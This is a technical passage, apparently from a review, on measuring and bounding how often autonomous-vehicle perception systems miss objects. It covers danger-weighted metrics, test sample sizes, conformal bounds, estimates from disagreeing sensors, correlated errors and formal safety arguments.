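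Posture also affects the miss rate. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used each pedestrian's labelled joints to work out how the person was standing and which way they faced. The detectors did worse on people with parallel legs, with straight arms, or seen from the side. The side view is the most worrying, because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road. Hidden legs and feet raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate when the left ankle was hidden was about 29 percentage points higher for ALFNet but only about 6 points higher for Cascade R-CNN, so much of the problem depends on the choice of detector.

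Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how lighting affects the camera detector YOLOv8x on BDD100K, a US driving dataset. They chose a confidence threshold on clear daytime images so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night.

The overall rate therefore depends on what the test set contains. Suppose a detector misses 20% of objects by day and 32% at night. It will miss about 21% in a test set where one image in ten was taken at night, and 26% in a set where half were. Both figures are too low for a vehicle that operates only at night, where the rate is 32%.

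### Weighting misses by danger

Most misses do no harm, so several groups have built metrics that ignore harmless misses or give dangerous ones more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) combines four factors into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest.

1. Quality. The detection score starts as the mean of two figures. One is 1 minus the ratio of misses and false alarms to labelled objects. The other is the average IoU of the matched boxes, with stricter demands on nearby objects. A similar pair covers tracking.
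2. Relevance. Volk and colleagues predict where the vehicle and each labelled object will be over 1.1 times the period the vehicle needs to brake to a standstill. A missed object is safety-critical if the predicted gap falls below a safe distance. They take that distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe driving.
3. Severity. From the likely impact speed and the kind of road user, they assign each critical miss a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 for a high probability of death. The worst miss in a frame sets that frame's factor.
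4. Delay. They measure how long the system takes to detect an object that has come within the safe distance, and count longer-than-average delays twice. This factor is 1 for delays up to 0.1 seconds and falls to 0 when the delay reaches the vehicle's braking time.

They apply the factors to the quality figures and then combine detection and tracking using weights that the user chooses. In one KITTI scene, they raised the speeds to make a collision possible. A detector found five of the nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its recall was 56% and its precision, the share of detections that are correct, was 100%. The safety score was 0 because one of the four missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course.

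Across longer KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN and a network called RRC both found 73% of objects, but Faster R-CNN scored 0.46 and RRC 0.69. YOLOv3 found only 60% but scored 0.48. Volk and colleagues infer that Faster R-CNN missed relevant objects or located them badly. They may be right, but the score also counts false alarms, and Faster R-CNN's precision was 58% against 86% for RRC, so false alarms may explain part of the difference between their scores.

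On a simulated country road, RRC found 14% of the objects but scored 0.79, rated "very good" on the metric's scale. The scene had only two objects, and one was too far away to matter. But with 14% recall and no false alarms, the published formula gives at most 0.57. The paper's discussion suggests that the calculation leaves out the distant object, so anyone using the published formula would get a different score.

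Such a score is not a probability, and Volk and colleagues say it isn't a percentage either. They chose the severity factors by judgement, getting 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range into quarters. The score also depends on the weights given to detection and tracking. A later metric, *EPSM* (2025), leaves out tracking and weights missed objects by the urgency and likely severity of a collision.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid arbitrary weights by using a physical quantity. They ask how hard the vehicle would have to brake if it noticed the missed object only now. For a stationary object, the answer is

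required braking = v² ÷ 2(R − v × t)

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, a stopped car that is still undetected at 30 metres requires 2.3 m/s², and at 15 metres 5.3 m/s². The highest value during the miss is the maximum deceleration rate. Kaul and colleagues call it safe below 2 m/s², critical from 4 and imminent above 6. They calculate it only for objects that could meet the vehicle within five seconds, given moderate acceleration, braking and sideways movement.

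On the nuScenes validation data, three detection systems each lost between 3,252 and 3,865 cars for some period. Across cars and trucks, 70% to 84% of the misses were safe by this measure. For each system, 696 to 919 of the lost cars were critical or worse. But the filter uses no map, so it includes cars on the far side of the road, and roughly 90% of the critical cars were not in the vehicle's path. If that share holds for each system, each lost only about 70 to 90 cars that were dangerous.

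Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two vehicles' outlines would overlap. Critical misses across all three systems fell from 2,946 to 47. The stricter filter may exclude misses that would lead to a collision after a later manoeuvre, so the smaller count isn't necessarily correct. The count can't serve as a rate of dangerous misses, because changing one filter reduced it by a factor of about 60.

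The measure also ignores how long a miss lasts, because it records only the peak. nuScenes is labelled twice a second, so the 1.4-second gap that could cause a collision in the stopped-car study would appear as two or three missed labels. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding cases to examine more closely, and advise against using them for safety certification.

### How many encounters a low rate requires

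To estimate the probability of a miss, testers must count encounters as well as misses. Suppose they define a sufficient miss in advance, observe n independent encounters and see k such misses. The observed rate is k ÷ n, but the true rate p could be higher. The exact binomial method sets the 95% upper bound at the value of p for which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. For three misses in 1,000 encounters, the observed rate is 0.3% and the upper bound is about 0.77%.

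If the miss rate is p, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a miss, for example, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers need 299,572 encounters without a single sufficient miss. Any miss raises the number:

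| Sufficient misses observed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299,572 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |
| 5 | about 1,051,000 |

At two relevant approaches an hour, as in the earlier invented example, the 299,572 encounters in the first row would take about 150,000 hours of driving, or 17 years nonstop. A detector that meets the limit could still fail the test. If its true miss rate were half the limit, it would get through all the encounters without a miss only 22% of the time, and with a true rate of 1 in a million it would do so 74% of the time. If the limit has to hold separately by day, at night and in rain, testers need 299,572 encounters in each condition.

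Frames from the same encounter don't count as separate trials, because misses in successive frames are correlated. At ten frames a second, a vehicle collects 299,572 frames in a little over eight hours. But if each encounter supplies 100 frames, those frames come from about 3,000 encounters, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 per encounter. A standard correction for the correlation divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, an encounter carries about as much information as two independent frames.

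ISO/PAS 8800 also gives an example of data that lacks independence, in which one frame is in the training data and the next, nearly identical frame is in the test data. Separate encounters aren't always independent either. For example, many nuScenes scenes are cut from the same long drive, so they share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

### Rejecting uncertain detections

The October 2026 study *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* shows how much the choice of unit matters. It concerns wrong detections, meaning boxes that match no labelled car, and its targets set no limit on misses. Its two authors trained four PointPillars lidar networks on KITTI and another four on nuScenes. Within each group, they merged the networks' boxes and kept a detection only if at least three of the four networks contributed to it. They then rejected detections whose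 uncertainty exceeded a threshold, using two measures of uncertainty: how much the networks disagreed about the box and how low their confidence was.

The main target was for wrong detections to make up at most 1% of the accepted detections in an average frame. Each threshold was chosen in one condition and tested in another, switching between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, or between the two datasets with their separate detectors. When frames were treated as independent, 168 of the 240 tests were conclusive, whether favourable or not. When whole recorded sequences were the independent unit, only five were conclusive, all at a looser limit of 10%. A 1% limit requires at least 299 independent sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, but the validation data held only 150 nuScenes scenes and 45 KITTI drives.

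Rejecting uncertain detections increases misses, because some of the rejected boxes are real cars. Even in the frame-based tests, thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A threshold can meet this limit by rejecting nearly everything, since a frame with no accepted detections contains no wrong ones. On KITTI, the merged detector found 85.8% of labelled cars before any rejection. If a threshold then kept 29% of those detections, the planner would receive detections for about a quarter of the labelled cars, and the miss rate would rise from about 14% to 75%.

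The three-out-of-four rule also causes some cars to be missed. The merging procedure starts from the first network's boxes, so a car that this network misses is lost even if the other three find it. The paper concludes that a safety argument using such a threshold also needs a target for missed objects, which testers can check by the same method. Checking that target would require its own independent sequences.

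### Conformal bounds on the miss rate

Conformal risk control starts from the misses instead. A tester sets a miss budget α, say 20%, and collects n labelled calibration images that played no part in training. For each image, the tester works out the fraction of labelled objects that the detector misses at a given confidence threshold. The method then selects the highest threshold for which

(sum of the n miss fractions + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

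The added 1 stands for the next image, on the assumption that the detector will miss everything in it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected miss fraction in the next image is then at most α, if the calibration images and the next image are independent draws from the same source. This guarantee holds for any detector and any number of images, provided that some threshold can meet the budget.

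The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn and all the images that might follow. With a particular calibration set, the miss rate can exceed the limit. A detector could also stay within a 20% limit while missing every child, if children were rare enough. Because the average is taken over images, it doesn't show whether misses occur in a row within an encounter.

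Here too, the miss rate depends on what counts as a miss. For the confidence threshold, Andéol and colleagues use losses that compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, and they deal with positions in a later step. At that stage, a box on a hedge can make up for a missed pedestrian. Taylor and colleagues require each box to match its object in position and class, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of a miss rate.

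Very low budgets cannot be met. Because of the added 1, meeting a budget of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration images without a miss. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, YOLOv8x did not detect 11% to 18% of objects at any usable threshold, so changing the threshold could not bring the miss rate below that.

The assumption of a common source fails when driving conditions change. Taylor and colleagues set a 20% limit on the miss rate and used DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. The guarantee applied only to the four conditions combined, and objects were harder to detect in fog. A vehicle that drives into a fog bank may face this higher miss rate for many minutes.

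Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather lowered the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in all conditions, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the night images from BDD100K, the same method produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to drive with. The vehicle would also have to recognise the weather itself, and the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog.

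A version of the guarantee covers changed conditions, but it weakens as the new images differ more from the calibration images. The allowance for this difference depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two sources of images. If calibration uses only day images and the vehicle then drives at night, no image could come from both sources, so the distance is 1, its maximum. The guarantee is then only that the miss rate is no more than 100%.

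Taylor and colleagues have since proposed letting the user state directly how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box if its estimated probability of being real reaches a cut-off set by that number. At ten false alarms per miss, the cut-off is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. They fitted the probabilities on BDD100K, and in the fog images from DAWN, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9.1% were real.

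## Fleet data without labels: estimating misses from sensors that disagree

Confirming a very low miss rate takes at least hundreds of thousands of encounters with objects. Cars on the road provide plenty of these encounters, but nobody labels them. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) worked out what labelling would cost a developer who wanted direct statistical evidence that an AI perception system is safer than a human driver.

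One estimate of the labelling cost starts from German traffic in 2019, when one person died for every 250 million kilometres driven. In the most favourable case, the developer labels one frame every ten metres. The estimate multiplies the distance by three to reach 95% confidence (the rule of three), by ten because people will probably expect more of machines than of drivers, and by two to leave half of the acceptable risk for causes other than perception. That gives 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. The least favourable assumptions give a cost more than 400,000 times higher.

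Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the factors of ten and two are guesses. But even if the developer counted injuries instead of deaths, which reduces the data needed about a hundredfold, the favourable case would still cost around €12 billion.

Disagreements between a vehicle's sensors can partly substitute for labels. If the lidar reports a car ahead for three seconds and the camera reports nothing, either the camera has missed a car or the lidar has reported one that isn't there. Software can count such disagreements across a fleet without human help. It can't count the objects that both sensors miss, because those cause no disagreement, and they are the ones the vehicle is most likely to hit.

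### Estimating what neither sensor reported

Suppose two sensors, A and B, watch the same stretch of road, and all false alarms have been removed. Both sensors report the same 900 objects, A alone reports another 60, and B alone reports another 30. Estimating how many objects both sensors missed is the same problem ecologists face when they trap animals twice and want to know how many they never caught.

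If the sensors' misses are independent, B does equally well on the objects that A detected and on those that A missed. Of the objects that A detected, B found 900 and missed 60, or 15 found for each one missed. Of the objects that A missed, B found 30, so it should have missed two. As a formula:

missed by both = (only A × only B) ÷ both = (60 × 30) ÷ 900 = 2

But B may do worse on the objects that A missed. The odds ratio measures this by dividing B's odds of detecting an object that A detected by its odds of detecting one that A missed. If the two sensors' detections are independent, the ratio is 1. If the ratio is 10, B finds only 1.5 of A's missed objects for each one it misses, so the 30 it found imply another 20 that both sensors missed.

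| | Odds ratio 1 | Odds ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects missed by both | 2 | 20 |
| All objects | 992 | 1,010 |
| Miss rate of A | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Miss rate of B | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Joint miss rate | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The counts of 900, 60 and 30 are the same in both columns, so we can't use them to tell which column is right. More driving wouldn't help, because the proportions would be the same in both cases however many objects were counted. The choice of odds ratio has only a moderate effect on each sensor's own miss rate, but it changes the joint miss rate tenfold, and the joint rate is what matters for a vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an object.

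Sensors can be this dependent without sharing any fault. Suppose that 810 of the 1,010 objects are easy and both sensors always detect them. The other 200 are hard, perhaps because they are small or far away. Sensor A detects 75% of the hard objects and B detects 60%, and their misses on these objects are independent. Both sensors then detect 90 hard objects, A alone detects 60, B alone detects 30, and neither detects 20. Adding the easy objects again gives totals of 900 detected by both, 60 by A alone and 30 by B alone.

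A developer who analysed the hard objects separately would get the right answer, since 60 × 30 ÷ 90 is 20. Sorting the data by distance, light and weather therefore helps, but it removes only the dependence caused by recorded conditions.

Real data also contain false alarms, which inflate the estimated miss rate. If 20 of the 60 objects that only A reported don't exist, B's estimated miss rate under independence is 4.3% instead of 6.3%. Matching errors have a similar effect. If the two sensors place the same car three metres apart and the software fails to pair the reports, a car that both sensors detected is counted as a miss for each of them.

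### A model with a hidden truth

*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a model, developed at the Technical University of Munich and Audi, that estimates misses and false alarms together. At each of a series of moments, every sensor reports whether it detects at least one object in a single area near the vehicle. The model's only input is the pattern of these reports, which can take 2ⁿ forms for n sensors, or eight for three sensors.

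Whether the area really contained an object is the hidden truth. The model has to estimate how often the area is occupied, how likely each sensor is to detect an object that is there, and how likely it is to report one that isn't. If the sensors err independently, the probability that lidar and radar report an object while the camera doesn't is

q × d(lidar) × d(radar) × (1 − d(camera)) + (1 − q) × f(lidar) × f(radar) × (1 − f(camera))

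where q is the probability that the area is occupied, d a sensor's detection probability and f its false-alarm probability. The first half covers a real object that the camera missed, and the second half covers a false alarm that lidar and radar happened to raise together. Further parameters describe how far the sensors' errors depend on one another.

The estimation is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that assigns a plausibility to each set of parameter values before any data are considered, and then gives more weight to the values that make the observed patterns likely. The output is a range of plausible miss rates for each sensor.

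This works only if the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them. One necessary condition is having at least as many freely varying pattern frequencies as unknowns. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ − 1 free frequencies, because the frequencies add up to one. If errors are independent, there are 2n + 1 unknowns. The last column below includes two more for each pair of sensors, one for shared misses and one for shared false alarms.

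| Sensors | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, dependence in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Two sensors are too few to estimate miss rates, even when their errors are independent, unless someone removes the false alarms first. Three are just enough if the errors are independent, but their data can't also test that assumption. With four sensors, a developer can model a simple form of dependence, such as one correlation for all misses and another for all false alarms. But this assumes that the errors of two cameras are as correlated as those of a camera and a radar.

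Even with enough frequencies, the equations fit equally well if "occupied" and "empty" change places, so the analyst has to assume that sensors are more likely to report an object when one is present than when none is. Where the data don't determine a parameter, the estimate mostly reflects the analyst's prior, which is also the source of its apparent precision.

Even with more sensors, an object that none of them ever detects, such as a dark tyre on a wet road, produces the same pattern as an empty area, so the model counts the area as empty. The estimated miss rates therefore apply only to objects that at least some of the sensors detect some of the time.

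Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, tested the approach on synthetic data, where they knew the truth. It recovered the correct reliabilities when the model adequately described the dependence between sensors. They say the main challenge is checking whether the model is adequate when there is no reference truth. If developers could do that, they could collect the data from ordinary human-driven cars with standard sensors.

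### Checking the estimates against real recordings

*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compares the model's estimates with a reference built from high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The test used real data from an area that five sensors covered at once. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the reference but didn't match it exactly.

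How useful an order-of-magnitude estimate is depends on the quantity being estimated. Detection probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 have the same order of magnitude, but the corresponding miss rates, 10% and 1%, differ by a factor of ten. A tenfold error in the miss rate would make the estimated harm rate wrong by the same factor.

Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied the model to object data from the Waymo dataset. They first had to convert the object lists into records of whether an object was present in an area. Their estimates of the sensors' reliabilities were close, but the estimation was not robust to changes in the parameter set.

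This dependence on settings is a serious weakness in a method meant for unlabelled data. A developer with only fleet data gets several different estimates and can't tell which are close to the truth. The developer could reduce the labelling, though not avoid it, by choosing the settings on a small labelled sample and then applying them to the fleet. This is reasonable as long as the fleet drives in conditions similar to those in the sample.

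The estimates also measure misses per time step rather than per encounter with an object. Berk and colleagues (2018) suggest making each time step span the several measurement cycles a sensor uses to confirm an object. That removes single-frame errors, but it doesn't show how long the remaining misses last.

### Why two channels could need less testing than one

Vehicle designers also try to keep the joint miss rate low. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) write in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* that perception can meet its safety requirements only with redundant sensor hardware, but that the amount needed is hard to specify. If the redundant parts fail independently, testing also takes much less effort.

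Suppose that perception may miss an object for a dangerously long time in at most one encounter out of 100 million. Confirming this by testing the whole system takes about 300 million encounters without such a miss. If the system consists of two independent channels and the vehicle brakes when either one reports an object, each channel may fail once in 10,000 encounters, because 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 is one in 100 million. Showing that a channel meets this limit takes about 37,000 encounters, which includes a small allowance for having to be right about both channels. The Israeli company Mobileye has made the best-known argument of this kind, for a camera-only channel alongside a channel that uses radar and lidar.

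Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, in the favourable case of their example, two independent channels reduce the 1.5 trillion labelled frames to 52 million, and three reduce them to 1.5 million. At the same cost per frame, the total cost falls from €1.16 trillion to about €40 million with two channels or €1.2 million with three.

A vehicle that brakes whenever any channel reports an object also brakes for every channel's false alarms. Berk and colleagues (2018) therefore consider voting. With three sensors and a two-out-of-three rule, the planner receives an object only if at least two sensors report it, so a false alarm or miss by a single sensor doesn't change the result. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, they estimate that testing the whole system would take about two billion hours, but testing each sensor would take only about 1,000 hours if errors are independent.

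These savings depend on how long an error lasts. In an earlier example with three identical sensors, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, set a target of one system error in ten million hours. For independent errors, the system's error rate is approximately

3 × (error rate of one sensor)² × length of one time step

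The calculation used time steps of 0.05 seconds, one measurement cycle. Each sensor is then allowed one error every 20 hours, and 40 hours of driving without an error are enough to show that it meets this limit. Errors that last longer are more likely to overlap between sensors. With a time step of 1.4 seconds, the length of the run of misses that could cause a crash in the stopped-car study, the same formula requires about 210 hours. That is still very little driving, so the result depends almost entirely on assuming that the sensors' errors are independent.

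### What happens when the errors are correlated

For two channels that each have a miss rate p, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independence to 1 if they always miss the same objects. When misses are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that one channel misses an object that the other has missed. The first term soon becomes negligible as p falls, and the joint rate is then about ρ × p. At a correlation of 0.01, the second channel reduces the miss rate by a factor of 100, however good the two channels are.

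In an example from the safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), two cameras with different detection algorithms each have a recall of 0.85. The sample claim is that both miss a vehicle with a probability of 2%, which is 0.15 × 0.15 rounded down. At a correlation of 0.27, as in the two-sensor example with an odds ratio of 10, the probability would be 5.7%. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for test results that demonstrate independence, warn that the figure depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and recommend a worst-case value if possible. Anyone who copies the 2% without these requirements will probably understate the probability that both cameras miss a vehicle, since darkness affects both.

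The effect is much larger at low error rates. Berk and colleagues calculated how the test time grows with the correlation for their three sensors and the target of one error in ten million hours. The rows below for correlations of 0.01 and 0.27 come from applying their model to two more values.

| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free test hours per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
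| 0.01 | about 570,000 |
| 0.27 | about 11 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

They also report that if each sensor already meets the system's target by itself, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the system's error rate about seven million times as high as under independence, though that is still only about three errors in a trillion hours. The table is more useful to a developer who wants to test less. At a correlation of 0.27, using three sensors reduces the testing that one sensor would need by only about 40%.

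### Measured correlations between networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines, and measured how often both networks were wrong about the same image. When both learned from the same data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Varying the network design or starting weights barely changed the correlation. Training the networks on separate halves of the data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

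A correlation of 0.58 between two networks' errors removes most of the benefit of the second network. The networks trained on separate letters were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 1.1% of the letters, but this correlation implies that both were wrong on about 6.5%.

To test whether the networks failed together only because some images were difficult, as the sensors did with the 200 hard objects, the researchers sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, still too high for the networks to be failing independently. It was close to 1 in the groups where the networks were most certain. A safety monitor would have trouble detecting these errors, because the networks' outputs agree and their confidence is high.

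Training can reduce the correlation, but it can also reduce accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues penalized two letter-reading networks for making the same errors. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and improved the networks' combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by making the networks worse. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

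Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Five networks each received views of three-dimensional handwritten digits from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24 without any penalty. At least one of the five was right for 97% of the digits, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, even the lowest correlations in these experiments would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

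None of these networks detects objects on a road, and views of a digit from five angles are more alike than a camera image and a lidar scan. Berk and colleagues (2018) expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar because they rely on different physics. That is plausible when the cause of a miss is low sun, which dazzles a camera but affects radar much less. It is less plausible when dense fog impairs both cameras and lidar, when a parked van hides a child from both, or when a pedestrian is so far away that the camera gets few pixels and the lidar few points. If the developer trains the camera and lidar networks on recordings from the same drives, both also lack examples of the same rare objects.

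Gottschalk and colleagues have therefore shown that independence can't be assumed, but not how strongly camera and lidar misses depend on each other in traffic. A few thousand labelled objects would easily be enough to measure a correlation like the 0.24 for the digits. The redundancy argument holds only if the correlation is far lower, and showing that it is takes far more data.

If channels A and B each miss one encounter in 10,000, the argument requires that B also miss at most one in 10,000 of the objects that A misses. To show this, a tester needs about 30,000 objects that A missed, all of which B caught. At A's miss rate, collecting them takes 300 million encounters, as many as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the confidence interval for a correlation.

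A large fleet could drive through 300 million encounters. Its logs would show the objects that A missed and B caught, but never an object that both missed. The lack of joint misses in the logs is therefore no evidence that none occurred, and the developer needs another way to find out what was there.

### Building the reference truth afterwards

Software on the vehicle has to process each frame in a fraction of a second, using only that frame and earlier ones, while software in a data centre can run a much larger model on the same recording, spend minutes on a few seconds of driving and look at later frames. Later frames are particularly useful because most objects become easier to detect as the vehicle approaches.

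Suppose that a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and first detects it at 35 metres. The offline software can locate the car exactly from the later frames, then work backwards to establish that it was already in the lane when the vehicle was 60 metres away. The vehicle took about 2.25 seconds to cover those 25 metres, so at ten frames a second the detector missed the car in about 22 consecutive frames. This calculation gives the length of the run of misses and the distance at which it ended, which Berk's model can't provide.

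The method is less certain for moving objects. If the sensors detected a cyclist before and after a gap, software can fill in the missing path fairly reliably. If they detected the cyclist only afterwards, the software has to guess where the cyclist came from. The software also has to check whether anything blocked the view, because a car hidden behind a lorry is a different problem from a car the detector missed in plain sight. A pedestrian who stands briefly at the kerb and then disappears behind a van may never appear clearly in any frame.

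A larger model can also share the smaller one's weaknesses. Suppose the onboard detector has ten dangerous misses per million encounters, all involving objects so unusual that the offline model misses eight of them too. The developer then measures two dangerous misses per million, one-fifth of the true rate. False detections by the offline model are easier to correct. When it detects an object that isn't there, the onboard detector appears to have missed something, and a person can review the recording and delete the false object.

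Gottschalk and colleagues suggest this approach in their outlook, using one or more strong networks to produce a substitute for the reference truth and comparing the disagreements with real errors on a moderate amount of hand-labelled data. They also mention training the onboard model as the "student" of these "teachers". That may well produce a better detector, but it makes the teachers a poor test of it, just as KITTI's incomplete labels were a poor test of a detector trained on them.

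A better sensor is a more independent source of reference truth than a larger model working from the same data. Berk and colleagues (2018) describe field tests with high-performance reference sensors, supplemented by manual labelling. Developers can fit such sensors to a few test vehicles but hardly to every customer's car, so they get better reference truth but from fewer encounters.

### Recording only the disagreements

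Storage limits what a fleet can send back. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sensors of one research vehicle produce 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre. A thousand such vehicles, each driving 100 kilometres a day, would produce more than three million gigabytes daily. The system it describes therefore runs several different perception models on the vehicle, compares their results and starts recording when they disagree too much.

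Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version of the system in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. It calculates a zone around the vehicle from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, size and braking ability. Inside this zone, the camera and the lidar must report the same objects, within set tolerances. The monitor ignores disagreements outside the zone to concentrate on objects the vehicle could soon reach. They tried this version on a model car in a laboratory, and the 2026 system has since run on real vehicles.

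These recordings are good for finding weaknesses and for retraining. They give a miss rate only if the vehicle also counts the encounters in which the models agreed, because the rate's denominator includes those encounters. The count takes almost no storage, so there is little reason to omit it.

The 2026 system also has a fallback that uses no trained model. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and applies fixed rules about size and shape to classify clusters as vehicles or pedestrians. A separate monitor switches to this fallback when it finds objects unlike those in the training data. For estimating misses, the fallback has an advantage over another neural network because it doesn't fail for lack of training examples. A cluster where every network detects nothing is worth recording, even if the rules can't classify it. The fallback still depends on the lidar, so it can't detect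 an object that reflects too little laser light.

People can check the remainder by labelling a random sample of encounters in which no sensors disagreed. If they label 3,000 and find no joint miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate in such encounters is below one in 1,000, which is still far above one in 100 million. The developer could tighten the bound by sampling only from conditions where joint misses seem likely, such as heavy rain at night. If those conditions make up 1% of encounters and contain all the joint misses, finding none in 3,000 labelled encounters would put the overall rate below one in 100,000, but this sample can't show that the other 99% contain none.

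## Formal safety arguments: from missed frames to a crash in one scenario

A formal safety argument uses probability theory to derive a crash rate from miss rates in single frames. It starts with the claim that the crash rate is below a set limit, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until each concerns something engineers can measure or look up. If all the smaller claims hold, it follows by arithmetic that the crash rate is below the limit.

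Salay and colleagues did this for the stopped car, using their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). An earlier, simpler braking example is based on the opposite assumption about how misses in successive frames are related.

### A simpler braking example

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) consider a vehicle driving at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road that is occasionally blocked by a stationary object. In every frame, the perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the vehicle brakes to a standstill once the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the vehicle hits the object only if perception fails in every frame of the buffer zone between the two distances.

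The expected number of collisions is then a product:

collisions per km = objects per km × probability that every frame in the buffer zone fails

The second factor is hard to estimate because nobody knows how failures in neighbouring frames depend on one another. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid the question by observing that perception can't fail in every frame more often than it fails in any single frame. If it fails in the last frame of the buffer zone in fewer than one approach in 1,000, then fewer than one approach in 1,000 ends in a collision, however the frames are related. If the vehicle encounters fewer than one object per 100 km, it has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 collisions per kilometre, or fewer than one per 100,000 km.

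Each of the two estimates has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. If the developer is 95% confident of each limit, the product of the two limits holds with at least 90% confidence.

This method can greatly reduce the testing needed. For a target of one collision in a million km, at 90% confidence, the paper sets limits of one object per 1,000 km and one failure per 1,000 approaches. If the true rates are half these limits, 15,922 samples of the perception system and 26,498 km of road data give each test an 80% chance of success. The paper doesn't mention that the chance of passing both is only about 64% if the tests are independent. Even so, it would take 2.3 million km without a collision to show the same thing by driving alone.

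The drawback is that the bound does not fall when the vehicle has several chances to detect the object. If the buffer zone holds two frames that fail independently, each in one approach out of 1,000, the true probability of a collision is one in a million, but the bound is still one in 1,000.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that misses in different frames are independent in order to prove that a vehicle is unsafe. Misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so this assumption makes the vehicle look safer than it is. A vehicle that exceeds the safety limit even under this assumption is therefore unsafe.

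Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 has adopted the decomposition in an annex. They find its mathematics clear but see two weak points: an analyst may overlook a dependence between the factors, and there is no established way to adapt a probability measured on an earlier system to a new one. They review ten ways to reduce test driving, including this one, and conclude that none can fully replace test driving.

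The example also leaves out much of a real vehicle, including a tracker. It doesn't include weather or lighting, and it assumes that unnecessary braking does no harm. Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't claim the example is realistic, and Salay and colleagues cite the missing environmental conditions as a reason for their own template.

### How ISCaP divides the crash rate

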